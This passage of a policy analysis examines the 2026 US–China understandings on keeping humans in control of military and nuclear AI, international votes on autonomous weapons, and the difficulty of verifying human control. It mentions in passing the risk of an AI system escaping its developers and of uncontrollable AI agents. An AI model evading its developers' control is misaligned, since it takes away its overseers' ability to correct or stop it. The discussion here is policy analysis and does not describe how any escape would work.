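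The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on Xinhua, quotes no promise about military operations. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi had used almost the same words about human control at the White House in September, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), so the Chinese account contains nothing clearly new.

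The two accounts are compatible, but they would restrict different things. Xi's sentence could be about a commercial system that escapes its developers, not about weapons. Bessent was talking about war, but he gave two versions of the rule. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made by AI, which would cover a single drone choosing a target. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions, which might not cover that drone, though he didn't define "major".

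"Involved" is just as vague. A commander who approved a month-long air campaign at the start and let software choose every target after that could still count as involved. American policy already lets a commander exercise the required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by launching a weapon that then selects its own targets. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China described the autonomous weapons it wanted to restrict as ones that humans cannot stop once they have started, a definition that excludes any weapon with a working off switch. Both governments could probably accept Bessent's rule without changing any weapon they plan to build.

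The two governments do not seem to have released a joint text, definition or means of verification. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), the White House did not answer The Epoch Times's request for details. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

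The claim about military operations therefore depends mainly on Bessent. He is well placed to know, because he leads US relations with China and had discussed the AI dialogue with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. He also had a reason to make the result sound substantial, since Reuters judged that Trump's trip to Asia had produced few tangible victories. The presidents most likely discussed the subject and agreed in general terms, without working out any obligations.

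The United States and China continued to compete in AI. At the end of September, less than a week after Xi's visit, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, published by Mint, reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, under a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written. Neither step breaks a rule about human involvement, but Washington and Beijing are at most restraining how they use military AI and are still competing to have more of it.

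### Endorsements and votes since 2023

The table lists the main attempts to get many states to accept rules on military AI. The three summits, in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña, belong to one series on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. None of these texts is legally binding.

| Step | Date | Support | Nuclear-armed states outside or opposed include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 states | Russia (no invitation), India, Israel |
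| US political declaration | From February 2023 | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | China, Russia, India |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2023 | 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions | Russia and India voted no; China abstained |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 states | China, Russia, India |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2025 | 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions | United States, Russia and Israel voted no |
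| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | December 2025 | 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions | United States and Russia voted no |
| Principles, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending | United States, China, Russia |

The American declaration is the clearest test of whether other states follow a single core state. The United States wrote it and invited others to join. It commits governments to test military AI properly, have senior officials oversee it, and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. The declaration spread widely, but mostly among American allies and partners, and Washington's main rivals ignored it. The first version also promised human control over nuclear use, its most important commitment on nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that clause before other states joined.

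The summits suggest that other states might also follow the core states out of an agreement. The United States and China both endorsed the text at The Hague, China declined in Seoul, and both countries declined in A Coruña, where support fell to 35 states. But support may have fallen for other reasons. The A Coruña text was more detailed, and many governments worried about falling behind Russia and China. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described these governments' position as a prisoner's dilemma.

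At the United Nations, 152 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and 164 voted for its successor in 2025, even though the United States supported the first and opposed the second. Governments evidently don't just copy the United States. But a vote is less of a commitment than an endorsement, because it needn't affect what a state's own army does, and many of the states in the majority have no such weapons.

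The vote on nuclear command is the most relevant to the Lima agreement. A year after Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, 118 governments supported a resolution on the same subject, but the United States opposed it. The resolution also covered the systems around that decision, so a government could reject the text and still intend to keep a human in charge. Most of the states that voted were already asking the nuclear powers for this restraint and didn't need an example from Washington or Beijing to persuade them.

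### How other states have responded

Russia should have been the easiest state to bring in, because Putin met Trump and Xi on the day they reached their understanding. Yet none of the four points in the three presidents' joint declaration concerns AI. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three powers. If adopted, it could eventually cover AI accidents.

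There is no public sign that Russia, India, Pakistan or Israel has changed a rule on military AI because of the 2026 understandings, which is unsurprising so soon after them. Some of these states could also say that they already keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. India's published nuclear doctrine, for example, has reserved the decision to retaliate for its political leaders since 2003. If India restated this now, it would appear to be following the United States and China without having changed its policy.

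Pakistan had called for a binding ban on autonomous weapons long before the Lima meeting. Its reasons partly concern India. In September 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council that India had used autonomous munitions in its attacks that May, the first time one nuclear-armed state had used them against another. Pakistan would be more interested in a promise from India than in one between the United States and China.

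The sharpest public reactions to Shenzhen came from governments that resented being left out, and those reactions were more about Ukraine than AI. European leaders met in Berlin to support Ukraine, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that "a Yalta format will not bring peace", referring to the 1945 conference at which three powers shaped post-war Europe. States might similarly resent a rule on military AI that came out of the same kind of meeting, even if they liked its content.

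### Why restraint on military AI may spread less easily

A government can get useful military AI without building an advanced model. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military described a tool for intelligence work based on Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had published. Neither the United States nor China can reliably stop other armies from adapting published models in the same way.

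Ukraine and Russia have both developed drones that can follow a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Other armed forces are studying the battlefield results, and the components are cheap and mostly civilian. Even if the United States and China stopped developing these drones, Ukraine and Russia would not have to wait for American or Chinese technology.

The larger difficulty is checking whether a human is in control. An inspector can watch a factory destroy nerve agent, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. But a drone that needs a person's approval to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, because the difference can be a software setting that the drone's owner can change in seconds.

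Even battlefield evidence may not settle whether a weapon acted autonomously. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made drones used in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator. Outside experts couldn't tell from the report whether the drones had chosen their own targets.

Human approval can also become a formality. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed this account and said that analysts examined targets independently. At the pace the officers described, one person could approve 180 targets an hour, and a human would still be involved in every strike.

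By the logic of Verdier's model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, if observers caught only 5% of violations, the benefits and penalties would have to be twenty times what a state could gain by cheating. States could keep secure logs of who approved each strike and show them to investigators after an incident. But the logs would also reveal how an army finds its targets, so few governments would want to share them with an enemy.

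Restraint may also hurt a weaker military more. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for each hit would fall from about 6.7 to 1.3. A rich state might make up for the lack of autonomous guidance with satellites, long-range missiles and more trained pilots, but Ukraine has fewer substitutes.

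The size of this disadvantage depends on how governments write the rule. In most of these attacks, a pilot still chooses the target before the software takes over, so a rule requiring human involvement would allow them. Stronger states also benefit from autonomy. American planners want large numbers of autonomous drones partly to offset China's advantage in ships and missiles near Taiwan.

The nuclear rule should be much easier for most states to accept, though perhaps not for one that expects an enemy to kill its leaders first. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. That may mean standing orders for officers rather than a machine that launches by itself. Either way, promising that the leader will always decide could make North Korea feel less able to deter such an attack, and the American promise to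 China doesn't reduce its fear of one.

### Two capitals first, or everyone?

In a 2023 essay, *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued that the United States and China were the only AI superpowers and should first talk about reducing the dangers to each other, then help create a wider order. They suggested that this order might eventually include an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear energy. Two governments with most of the advanced systems can settle technical questions more easily than 190 can, and a worldwide agreement that neither of them accepts would achieve little.

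China has endorsed part of this approach. Guo Jiakun, who speaks for the foreign ministry in Beijing, described the dialogue with Washington as an important route towards governing AI worldwide and said China wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent described a different second step, saying that future talks could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities away from terrorists and other non-state groups. This resembles the joint enforcement behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since the United States and China could both want to restrict others while keeping their own systems.

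Chinese companies publish powerful models for anyone to use, which would complicate joint enforcement. The superpowers of the 1960s didn't have this problem, because neither intended to give away the weapons they wanted to keep from others. Bessent has called Chinese models dangerous and blamed them for AI-based cyberattacks. Washington would probably want Beijing to restrict the releases first. Beijing might see this as a request to give up one of its main advantages while the United States keeps restricting China's supply of chips.

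The United States also does not currently support extending rules from two states to many. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He was open to rules with Xi, but these might not spread to other countries without an effort to include them. The two countries might also choose a weak rule that suits them both. If "no major operation without a human" became the accepted standard, other governments could treat smaller operations without a human as permitted.

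Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that September's limited results may be close to the most that US–China relations allow, VOA reported. If so, other states would wait a long time for the two countries to produce a strong rule.

Many governments therefore want smaller states or the United Nations to lead. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that select and attack people without human control. Austria sponsored the resolutions on autonomous weapons, and Mexico led the one on nuclear command. These states can agree on a stricter text because they don't need to satisfy the militaries that the rules would restrict most. But the main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under a consensus rule, so the United States, Russia or India can block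 an agreement.

Governments could bypass the consensus rule, as they did with landmines. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines without the United States, Russia or China. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave because of the Russian threat. This suggests that a treaty can spread widely without the core states but is fragile where one of them threatens a member. A ban on autonomous weapons could weaken in the same way, and more quickly, because an army can change software much faster than it can build up stocks of mines.

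### What would count as following

The most informative states are Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Britain and France promised human control over nuclear use before China did, so their support for it now would show very little. Several kinds of action by other states would be evidence of following:

- A nuclear-armed state could make a new promise about nuclear use that goes beyond its existing doctrine, and cite the Lima or Shenzhen understanding as a reason.
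- An army could change its written rules, training or purchases, for example by cancelling a weapon that chooses its own targets.
- Two other rivals, such as India and Pakistan, could set up their own channel for AI incidents and model it on the American–Chinese one.
- One of the 53 governments that opposed the UN resolution on nuclear command or abstained could support a later version and explain the change by pointing to the core states.

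If drone exporters required a human approval step that buyers couldn't remove, this would also lower risk, but it would be enforcement through trade. A new signature from a state that neither has nor plans to acquire autonomous weapons would be weak evidence of any effect. Governments could also copy the core states' competition. If several armies cited the American autonomous warfare command when setting up their own, the spillover would be negative.

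India and Pakistan set up a military hotline eight years after the United States and the Soviet Union did, so we can conclude almost nothing from a few days of silence after Shenzhen. A published text would make the test much easier, because other governments can hardly adopt a rule that the United States and China haven't defined. Trump and Xi will have an early chance to produce a text at the Group of 20 summit in Florida in December 2026, where they expect to meet again.

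### The four questions

It is too early to say whether the 2026 understandings came before restraint elsewhere, because there is no such restraint yet. The Lima agreement followed the American, British and French promises of 2022 and a vote by most UN members for work on autonomous weapons. So the demand for rules didn't start with the United States and China, although their agreement did bring in China.

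No government is known to have adopted a rule on military AI and cited Lima as the reason. It is too early to expect one to cite Shenzhen. The clearest response to a core state's initiative is still the one to the American declaration, which other countries, mostly those friendly to the United States, endorsed in 2023 and 2024.

It is also too early to separate the effect of the 2026 understandings from other causes. So far, the war in Ukraine, fear of falling behind and local rivalries explain armies' actions at least as well as any agreement between Washington and Beijing. A serious AI accident could make this harder, since it might frighten many governments into adopting similar rules at the same time.

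It should later be possible to compare how other nuclear-armed states respond to the two rules. Both governments have stated the rule on nuclear decisions, while only an American official has described the one on major military operations. If other nuclear-armed states adopt the first and ignore the second, joint support from the core states may be part of the reason. Another reason may be that keeping a human in charge is much easier to accept for nuclear decisions, which leaders already want to make themselves.
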